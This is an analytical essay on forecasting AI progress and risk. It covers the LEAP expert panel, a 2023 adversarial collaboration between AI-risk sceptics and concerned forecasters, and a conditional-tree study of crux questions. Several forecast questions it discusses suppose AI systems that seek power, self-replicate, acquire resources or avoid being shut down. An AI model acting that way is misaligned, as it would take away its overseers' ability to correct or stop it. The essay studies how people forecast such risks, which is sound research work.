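The institute's largest project on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people regularly since June 2025. The panel has 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys. Narayanan, one of the leading gradualists, co-wrote the LEAP paper, but nobody who wrote *AI 2027* did.

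Most LEAP questions have an ordinary resolution source, such as government employment statistics. For one question about overall progress, the institute wrote three long descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In shortened form:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Rapid but unrevolutionary advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
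| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer |
| Self-driving cars | None that can go everywhere a human driver can | Cars that can | Cars that are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
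| Household robots | Can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | As fast as most people, in any US home | Faster than most people, anywhere in the world, and can fix the plumbing |

The descriptions cover what AI can do at a reasonable cost, and forecasters should ignore whether anybody uses it. This makes the scenarios easier to compare but leaves out most of what gradualists care about. The main exception is the claim about research, which conflicts with their view that real-world trials limit how fast research can go.

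In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches progress by then. The forecasters predict what percentage of panelists will choose each one. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

If the panel has changed a lot or no longer exists, the institute will recruit a substitute panel that is 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry professionals and 35% policy experts. The question used those proportions, but the panel described in *Introducing LEAP* was about 22% computer scientists and 20% economists. This mismatch may not affect the result, but anyone who dislikes the substitute panel's verdict could cite it as an objection.

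The institute at first reported the 23% as the experts' probability that progress would be rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a blogger who writes as titotal showed why this was wrong. A forecaster's best answer can differ from her probability of rapid progress. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is her best answer because the institute scores squared errors. If it scored absolute errors, she should answer 20%, since that is by far the most likely result.

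The institute corrected its wording, but nobody knows how many panelists had made the same mistake. At least one superforecaster admitted he had. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended asking about the panel's vote. He argued that the institute can score the answer, while people in 2030 might disagree about which scenario had come true. He added that a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about his colleagues. titotal replied that a single number can't separate a panelist's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel. He recommended also asking for the plain probability, even though nobody can score it. This seems right, and it would add only one question.

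Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the "slow" scenario described remarkable progress. She noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. But some people told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. These readers disagreed about whether the same detailed text described the present or an unlikely future, so in 2030 they could easily vote differently after watching the same events.

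### Forecasts of AGI in 2026

The LEAP panel also judges a question about AGI. In an April and May survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, if it happens.

To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it can cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. A footnote summarizes the definition as AI that outperforms the top humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top is a different standard from the 90th percentile, so a panelist who remembered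 only the footnote could vote differently.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A headline that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore be misleading. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance of an arrival by 2050 gives about 40%. (This is only a rough guide, since it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

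It is also hard to tell whether such dates reflect evidence or habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an old tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future. In 2026, the panel's medians were 21 and 24 years away. Asking the same people repeatedly should help, because if their median date moves a year later each year, they are probably following the habit.

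The survey offers some evidence that people change their minds. In 2025 and 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months, although 74% of all participants moved by less than a point. The institute considers the question too subjective to resolve, so nobody can say which events caused the shift or whether the new estimates are better.

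Short-term questions provide a firmer check. Panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the panel expected by December had happened by 8 May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same pattern in an earlier survey on AI's role in AI research, in which benchmark scores rose faster than most panelists had expected in the near term.

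### Would a panelist concede?

LEAP's experts disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. For example, the most optimistic quarter expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expect 10% or less.

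Profession explains little of the disagreement between forecasters. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts across many questions, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce. An organiser who wants a panel that both camps will trust therefore has to ask people what they think about AI, because inviting equal numbers of economists and computer scientists isn't enough to balance their views.

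Near-term questions can also separate the camps to some extent. In another survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark gains than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI cautions that the two views needn't go together, since people can expect human-level AI late for reasons other than slow benchmark gains.

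None of these forecasts commits a panelist to changing her mind. She has agreed only to give the institute a number, and a bad forecast can at most lower her score and her payment. Suppose a gradualist on the panel predicts that 70% of her colleagues will choose "rapid progress" in 2030, because she thinks they are easily impressed. If exactly 70% do and she votes for "slow progress" herself, she gets a perfect score without conceding anything.

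## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 people who disagreed about AI, half "concerned" and half "sceptical", to work together to find events before 2030 that would change their estimates of the danger. LEAP never required its panelists to say what would change their minds.

The two groups' larger disagreement was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so they are only rough stand-ins for the fast-takeoff and gradualist camps. But the sceptics used many gradualist arguments, such as that companies would take a long time to deploy new AI and that society would react to early signs of danger.

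### Choosing people who disagreed

The 11 sceptics came from the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people who would probably say more than 10%. They began with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

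Participants could choose how much time to spend. The median sceptic spent 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics spent longer partly because they read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other texts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk.

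Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group. On each call, both had to summarise the other's views and then try to think of cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
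|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they lowered them because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were suddenly talking about regulation.

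When asked how much particular policies would change their forecasts, concerned participants often expected to move very little. A few of them then moved a lot because policymakers had started paying attention, including one who went from 60% to 30%. This was a small, accidental test of whether people can predict their own changes of mind, and they did badly, which is awkward for the whole method.

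The failure to converge isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars often had new experimental results to discuss, while the participants in 2023 had only each other's arguments and the news.

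To check whether the groups understood each other, the researchers asked everyone to name the best three arguments on each side, and found that each group could describe the other's case quite well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission is important because this argument mirrors the sceptics' favourite, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

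### From 250 ideas to a ranking

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into questions, 33 in all, and asked participants for "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes each. They then used the best ideas to write four questions more carefully, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each.

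For example, the quick version of one of the four questions asked whether the US would be implementing at least four of the 12 AI policies that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had proposed. The careful version raised the threshold to five, listed the kinds of evidence that would count, such as statutes, executive orders and credible news reports, and sent ambiguous cases to a panel of experienced forecasters, with equal numbers recommended by each group.

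Both groups had reason to accept that panel, but most of the study's judges were less neutral. For another question, a panel chosen by the concerned group alone would decide whether somebody had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Even the ultimate question depended on a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers, more than 80% of whom would have to agree that AI had caused the catastrophe.

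For each possible crux, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe given a "yes". The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe given a "no". They then calculated how informative each question was to each person, and how much it should narrow or widen the disagreement in each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

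### Which answers would matter, and to whom

The table shows the top questions for each group and two that should reduce the disagreement between the groups. All figures are medians. The middle columns give each question's value of information as a share of the maximum. A positive figure in the last column means the answer should reduce the disagreement.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of "yes" (concerned / sceptical) | Value to concerned | Value to sceptical | Expected reduction in disagreement |
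|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| An evaluator finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% / 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
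| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| AI autonomously sways a democratic election | 2% / 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.03% | −0.04% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 0.38% | 0.04% | 2.01% |
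| The US and China join an AI safety body that understands existential risk | 25% / 15% | 0.71% | 0.03% | −0.93% |
| The computing power needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% / 2% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |

The researchers ranked the questions by absolute value, which favours people who start out uncertain, and concluded that the groups' top cruxes had almost nothing in common. The concerned group's best question scores 0.0064, while the sceptics' best scores 0.00016, 40 times lower. But when the questions are ranked by share of the maximum, the evaluator question comes second for the sceptics, so there is a little more common ground than the original ranking suggests.

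Each group would learn most if people on its own side changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants would simply copy their peers. If people whose judgement you trust become much more worried, they have probably seen something convincing. But the two groups trust different people. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that a change in those researchers' views wouldn't affect their forecasts at all.

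That question would probably drive the groups further apart. The researchers illustrate this with a concerned participant they call Riley, who starts at 30%, and a sceptic, Claire, who starts at practically zero. Riley would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire wouldn't move either way. Since a "no" is much more likely, the gap of 30 percentage points should grow to about 33.

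Six questions, some on popular topics, had no value to the median person in either group. One was whether US growth would average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, or didn't think 4% would be very surprising. A large difference between forecasts also isn't enough to make a question a crux. Another of the six was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. The concerned group gave this an 80% chance and the sceptics 10%, but the median person in each group wouldn't have learned anything about the danger from the answer.

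The wording of some questions was probably at fault. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and protect themselves. But the question about it required only four peer-reviewed demonstrations. One participant thought these would be easy to produce, and another said his forecast was meaningless without knowing who would judge them.

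Other events would be alarming but seemed too unlikely to be valuable cruxes. For example, if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave those disasters a 0.25% chance.

The results look better when judged by each participant's own best question. The median participant's best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% in the sceptical group. These figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than thirty rough guesses tends to be high partly by luck. The researchers also found, in their own uncertainty analysis, that they couldn't reliably rank many of the questions.

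### The evaluator question

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then known as ARC Evals), or a project with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. Either its quick or its careful version was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best question came first for only seven.

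Even so, the answer wouldn't remove much disagreement. In the median pair, a sceptic called Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and would hardly change the catastrophe forecast in response. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and would raise the catastrophe forecast to 30.5% after a "yes" or lower it to 19.4% after a "no". The gap between them, now 22.7 points, would therefore widen to about 30.3 after a "yes" or narrow to about 19.2 after a "no".

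Their combined forecast gives "yes" a 22% chance. At that probability, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the institute's logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a drop of 1.22 points, but they seem to have applied the percentage to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps gives 21.7 points, a drop of about one point.

Most of this reduction comes from the chance that 2030 ends without such a finding, which would make concerned people like Yael slightly less worried. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gives a "yes" only a 1% chance.

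A "no" is therefore a problem because it could mean two things. The question depends on whether an evaluator has reached a conclusion, so it would also resolve "no" if the models had these abilities but nobody had tested for them properly. A concerned participant could then reasonably refuse to be reassured by a "no".

Participants could also interpret a "yes" in different ways. Some concerned participants would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected, while others would be less worried because evaluators had caught the problem in time. A sceptic called James pointed out that models might have the abilities only in a very weak form.

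A reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong, found the condition about avoiding shutdown ambiguous. It could require an AI only to keep spare copies of itself running on ordinary rented computers, or it could require the AI to be able to take over secured private ones. For the most advanced models, which need specialised hardware, the reader thought the second task would take a team of human engineers and be much harder than the question's other conditions.

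No one replied to the comment, and the full resolution criteria don't settle the matter. They require tests in realistic conditions but let the evaluator decide what counts as effective. If evaluators disagree, a panel tries to work out what most of them believe. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group, decide which projects are similar enough to METR to count.

At least one participant, a concerned forecaster called Wesley, noticed the same difficulty and wrote that his answer "varies massively" with what counts as resisting shutdown. If this was also true of other forecasters, some of the gap between the groups' forecasts of 25% and 1% may come from the wording. The researchers could have tested this by asking for separate forecasts on the easy and hard versions of the question.

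### The definition of catastrophe

The ultimate question had a similar problem. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is precise, but another reader told the Forecasting Research Institute that it covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. If AIs seized power, kept some humans alive and ran a booming economy, the question would resolve "no".

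The institute replied that it had first wanted a broader definition that included a permanent dystopia, but couldn't find satisfactory resolution criteria for it. Its concerned advisers had thought the narrower definition would cover enough of the danger. The researchers had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the gap was still very large for a less extreme outcome.

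### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about longer periods and a wider range of harm. Both groups were about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed mostly about when harm would happen, but gave fairly similar chances that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad on average.

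| At least one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics argued that some important jobs would still need people, that robots would take longer than software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

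This partial agreement can't help settle the argument soon, and it depends on adding together very different harms. The groups' forecasts for extinction that AI intentionally causes by 2100 were still far apart, at 12% and 0.02%.

The question closest to the dispute between fast takeoff and gradual change was whether world output would, in some year up to 2070, be more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year. Under this wording, a quick recovery from a recession would not count. The World Bank's figures would normally settle the question. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15%, and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%.

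However, the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some expected it to show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought that AI this useful would also be dangerous. The researchers' measure suggests that learning the answer would increase disagreement about catastrophe by about 5%. The answer would still be excellent evidence about whether AI will transform the economy quickly, so whether a question is a good crux depends on which argument it is supposed to settle.

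### Different ideas of what needs proving

Rosenberg and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from general beliefs about the world. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group starts from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expects trouble for humans once AI is much more capable than people. Both groups accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics apply this to the claim that AI would kill everybody, and the concerned group to the claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

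The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing dangerous things, which helps explain why the evaluator question interested them.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this may have more to do with the burden of proof than with temperament. Nobody has built an AI that could wipe out humanity, so a sceptic can point to history. Anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, which takes a longer argument. Another reader agreed but thought this still counted against the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

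A third reader asked whether the concerned participants also trusted such arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only on AI might be special pleading. The study doesn't show whether they did, because all its questions were about AI.

### Twenty-two people

The study had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed about AI risk. This was sensible for studying disagreement, but the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The participants also came from two narrow networks, one built around forecasting tournaments and the other around Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025, but it has the same sampling limits.

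Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about how much it proves that the sceptics weren't persuaded. One thought the concerned group's case looked weaker because careful people with good forecasting records had studied it for so long and rejected it. Another objected that the researchers had picked those people for their scepticism. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics commented that it was still informative that so many hours of debate hadn't moved them.

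That reply seems to understate the objection. The sceptics had already spent months in the XPT and their forecasts there were still below 1%, so they were unusually unlikely to change their minds in a second round. The XPT itself is better evidence here, because its superforecasters weren't chosen for doubting AI risk and they hardly changed their forecasts either.

Views varied within each group. On the evaluator question, many pairs would be no closer to agreement after learning the answer, and a few would be further apart. The researchers suspect they were measuring many views of AI risk, not two. They also didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, so nobody can add up the small effects of separate cruxes.

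### The 2030 questions so far

Most of the questions run until 2030. The one about compulsory testing could still resolve either way. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026).

Another question was whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or the Collatz conjecture. It should now resolve "yes". In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026).

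The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of the sceptics. It would be hard to conclude from this that AI is safer than the concerned group thought. The participants hadn't expected the answer to matter much. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' forecasts were 0.12% and 0.10%.

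## Experiments with conditional and crux questions

The best crux from the 2023 collaboration would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between the median sceptic and the median concerned participant. Researchers have looked for better questions by interviewing experts separately, by asking about the speed of AI progress instead of extinction, and by having AI write the questions.

### Building a conditional tree

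McCaslin and colleagues ran the Conditional Trees study from May 2022 to October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, individually for about an hour each. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. The researchers wanted a mix of opinions, but they found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. Only one put it below 1%. The three superforecasters provided some balance, as all of them put it below 10%.

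A conditional tree is a diagram that links events in the near future to one in the distant future. A typical interview built it like this:

1. The expert gives her probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.
2. She thinks of events that could happen by 2030, that are at least 10% likely, and that would make her much more worried.
3. She picks the best one, describes it in more detail, and says what her probability of extinction would be if it happened.
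4. The interviewer adds the event to the diagram. They then repeat the exercise for 2050 and 2070, looking for stronger and stronger signs of danger.

For example, an expert might start at 10%, rise to 15% after her 2030 event, to 30% after her 2050 event, and to 60% after her 2070 event. To calculate how informative these events are, a researcher also needs to know how likely the expert thinks each one is. The interviewers didn't ask for this, and the researchers later wrote that they should have. They also found that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more probable ones. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't keep to the format.

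### From an expert's worry to resolution criteria

Few of the experts had experience of writing forecast questions, so a team at the Forecasting Research Institute wrote 75 questions from the interviews. One expert had imagined AI locking lots of people out of some important part of life, for instance by putting them on a blacklist, and the authorities responding badly. In the finished question, the answer is "yes" if by 2030 AI systems in any country do at least one of these things:

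- freeze the assets of 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year
- keep 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movements of more than 3% of residents for three months
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally shut more than 5% of citizens out of certain housing or jobs for a year

A judge could apply this list much more easily than the expert's description, but the list no longer includes the bad response. The first item might also happen for mundane reasons. As a guide, the question writers noted that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime, or about one for every 80 people. If AI made such decisions and the freezes lasted a year, a fraud detector that flagged too many accounts might be enough for a "yes", which a gradualist could accept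 without learning anything about extinction.

Another question ended up further from the expert's idea, which was that AI systems would help to develop other AI systems, a claim central to the fast-takeoff camp's argument. The finished question, due at the end of 2026, requires two of the following: three academic review articles written solely by AI in fairly good journals, three commercial apps written solely by AI, and a survey in which over 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors say they couldn't do their current research without AI. The expert had mentioned review articles as an example, but none of the three conditions concerns AI research.

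When the writers stayed closer to an expert's meaning, they often needed somebody's opinion to settle the question. One question depends on whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is at least 90% confident that there is an AI that fits his definition of an advanced, strategically aware planner. Carlsmith has written at length about the dangers of such systems, so a sceptic might not want him as the judge.

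### Nine times as informative

Eight sceptical superforecasters, all of whom had taken part in the 2023 collaboration, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these answers to help choose 13 questions for a longer survey, where the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven concerned experts also answered some of the 13, but only four to six saw any one question. For comparison, the researchers added popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a website where people bet play money.

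The table shows how much of each group's uncertainty about extinction an answer should remove, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2030, biologists think an extinction-level pathogen will become feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
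| AI makes over $1 million a year of purchases on its own by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a famous Turing test bet by 2030 (platform question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 (platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

For questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative, on average, as the platform questions (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

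Despite the ninefold difference, both sets of questions were worth little, with the platform questions at only about 0.1% of the maximum and the interview questions at about 1.2%. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the researchers had chosen most of the interview questions for looking informative, partly to these same eight people, and had chosen the platform questions for their popularity. Comparing the platform questions with a random sample of the 75 would have been fairer.

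A single person also produced most of the top score for 2030. This superforecaster gave the blacklist question a 0.5% chance of "yes", but a "yes" would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of their estimated extinction risk therefore came from futures in which this happened, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. The average for the other seven was about 0.5%. Three of those seven wouldn't have changed their forecasts after a "yes", and one would have become less worried.

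The study gives some reason to distrust quick ways of choosing questions. The superforecasters' highest-scoring question, worth 6.34%, was about AI accidentally killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond well. The researchers had dropped it after the one-minute forecasts and only brought it back for a later survey. They also asked five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to guess which questions those experts would value. For the 2030 questions, the colleagues tended to give higher ratings to questions the experts valued less. A question on AI making purchases, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second with the experts. A question writer should therefore probably ask members of each camp directly, even if she thinks she knows their views.

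The nine-fold result also applies only to the superforecasters, because the concerned experts didn't rate the full set of platform questions. They did rate the exam-based Metaculus question about human-machine parity, and it was about 30 times as valuable to them as to the superforecasters. A gradualist might dispute that question's relevance.

If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average be more worried, while the superforecasters would be less worried. The researchers suspect that the superforecasters would take the lack of an *aligned* AGI to mean that there was no AGI at all. A writer could avoid this ambiguity by asking first whether any AGI exists, and then whether it is aligned.

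It can be unclear whether a shocking event should raise or lower estimates of AI risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if the blacklist event happened as if it didn't. The reader thought such a scare might frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that the sample was tiny and that people might react less strongly to lost bank accounts than to deaths. They added that in the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group had expected a series of deadly AI accidents to lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

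### Several answers at once

The 2023 collaboration did not settle how people would react if several surprising things happened together. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about combinations of four questions: the blacklist, the pathogen, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. Each person gave probabilities for the 16 possible combinations of answers, which had to add up to 100%, and a probability of extinction if each combination occurred.

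Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would be about ten times as high if all four answers were "yes", and about a third as high if all four were "no". Several questions together can therefore change the forecast of a group that would barely respond to any one of them alone.

However, the same people's average had been about 0.25% in the main survey of July 2023. By the time they finished the 16 combinations in the first half of 2024, one had moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, although all four questions were still open. Both estimates had roughly quadrupled, a larger increase than the average superforecaster expected after a "yes" to most of the questions in the survey. The researchers think the cause may have been the news in between or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios.

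### What happened on public platforms

The institute posted several of the questions on Metaculus and Manifold in August 2024. It suspected, probably correctly, that people might find them less fun than simpler ones. The popular questions in its comparison had each attracted hundreds of people, one of them over a thousand. The blacklist question, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, had 16 forecasters on Metaculus by January 2025, and Manifold's version had five traders in December 2025. The power-seeking question, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, had eight traders on Manifold in May 2025.

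The Metaculus crowd gave the blacklist event a 7.9% chance, and the Manifold crowd gave it 34%. With so few forecasters, the difference could be chance. But the superforecasters (16%) and experts (37%) had also differed, and each forecaster may have imagined a different mix of tyranny and fraud detection. Anyone who needs many forecasts on questions like this will probably have to pay for them.

### A threefold acceleration

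Extinction is only loosely related to the dispute between the fast-takeoff camp and the gradualists. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on a much closer topic, whether AI that can do AI research would greatly speed up AI progress and how that would affect society. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience in technical AI research or AI forecasting.

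The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that rate, a year's worth of the earlier progress would take at most four months.

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train an AI model. Effective compute also counts better algorithms, measured as the extra computing power that would have had the same result. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for any given performance, effective compute has quadrupled. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the idea has been common in this field since Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 forecast of when AGI would arrive. Later takeoff models use it to estimate how far AI must improve to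 go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them.

The word "threefold" can mislead, because effective compute grows by multiplication. Suppose it grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in total. To repeat this in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year, which is the old yearly factor cubed rather than tripled.

Measuring any of this is difficult. Under METR's definition, a team would take the algorithms available at the time of a weaker model and spend about three months adapting them to more computing power. The factor is an estimate of how much more computing power the team would have needed to match a later, stronger model. Nobody will run this experiment, since it might take a thousand times more computing power than anyone has. And if the old algorithms could not have matched the stronger model at any scale, the factor is undefined.

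Somebody must also decide when two very different models perform equally well. Researchers have often measured performance by how well a model predicts the next word, but this misses improvements made after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. No single benchmark covers the full range from weak to strong models. METR therefore imagined a hypothetical panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. Without real members and a rule for choosing them, the question has no judge whom both camps have accepted. The camps could also argue about economic value, because a gradualist would expect it to depend on how far companies have learned to use a model.

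The deadline raises a smaller problem. The last two-year period that fits before it covers 2027 and 2028. If progress took off in late 2028, the answer could still be "no", and the fast-takeoff camp could fairly say that its forecast was a few months early.

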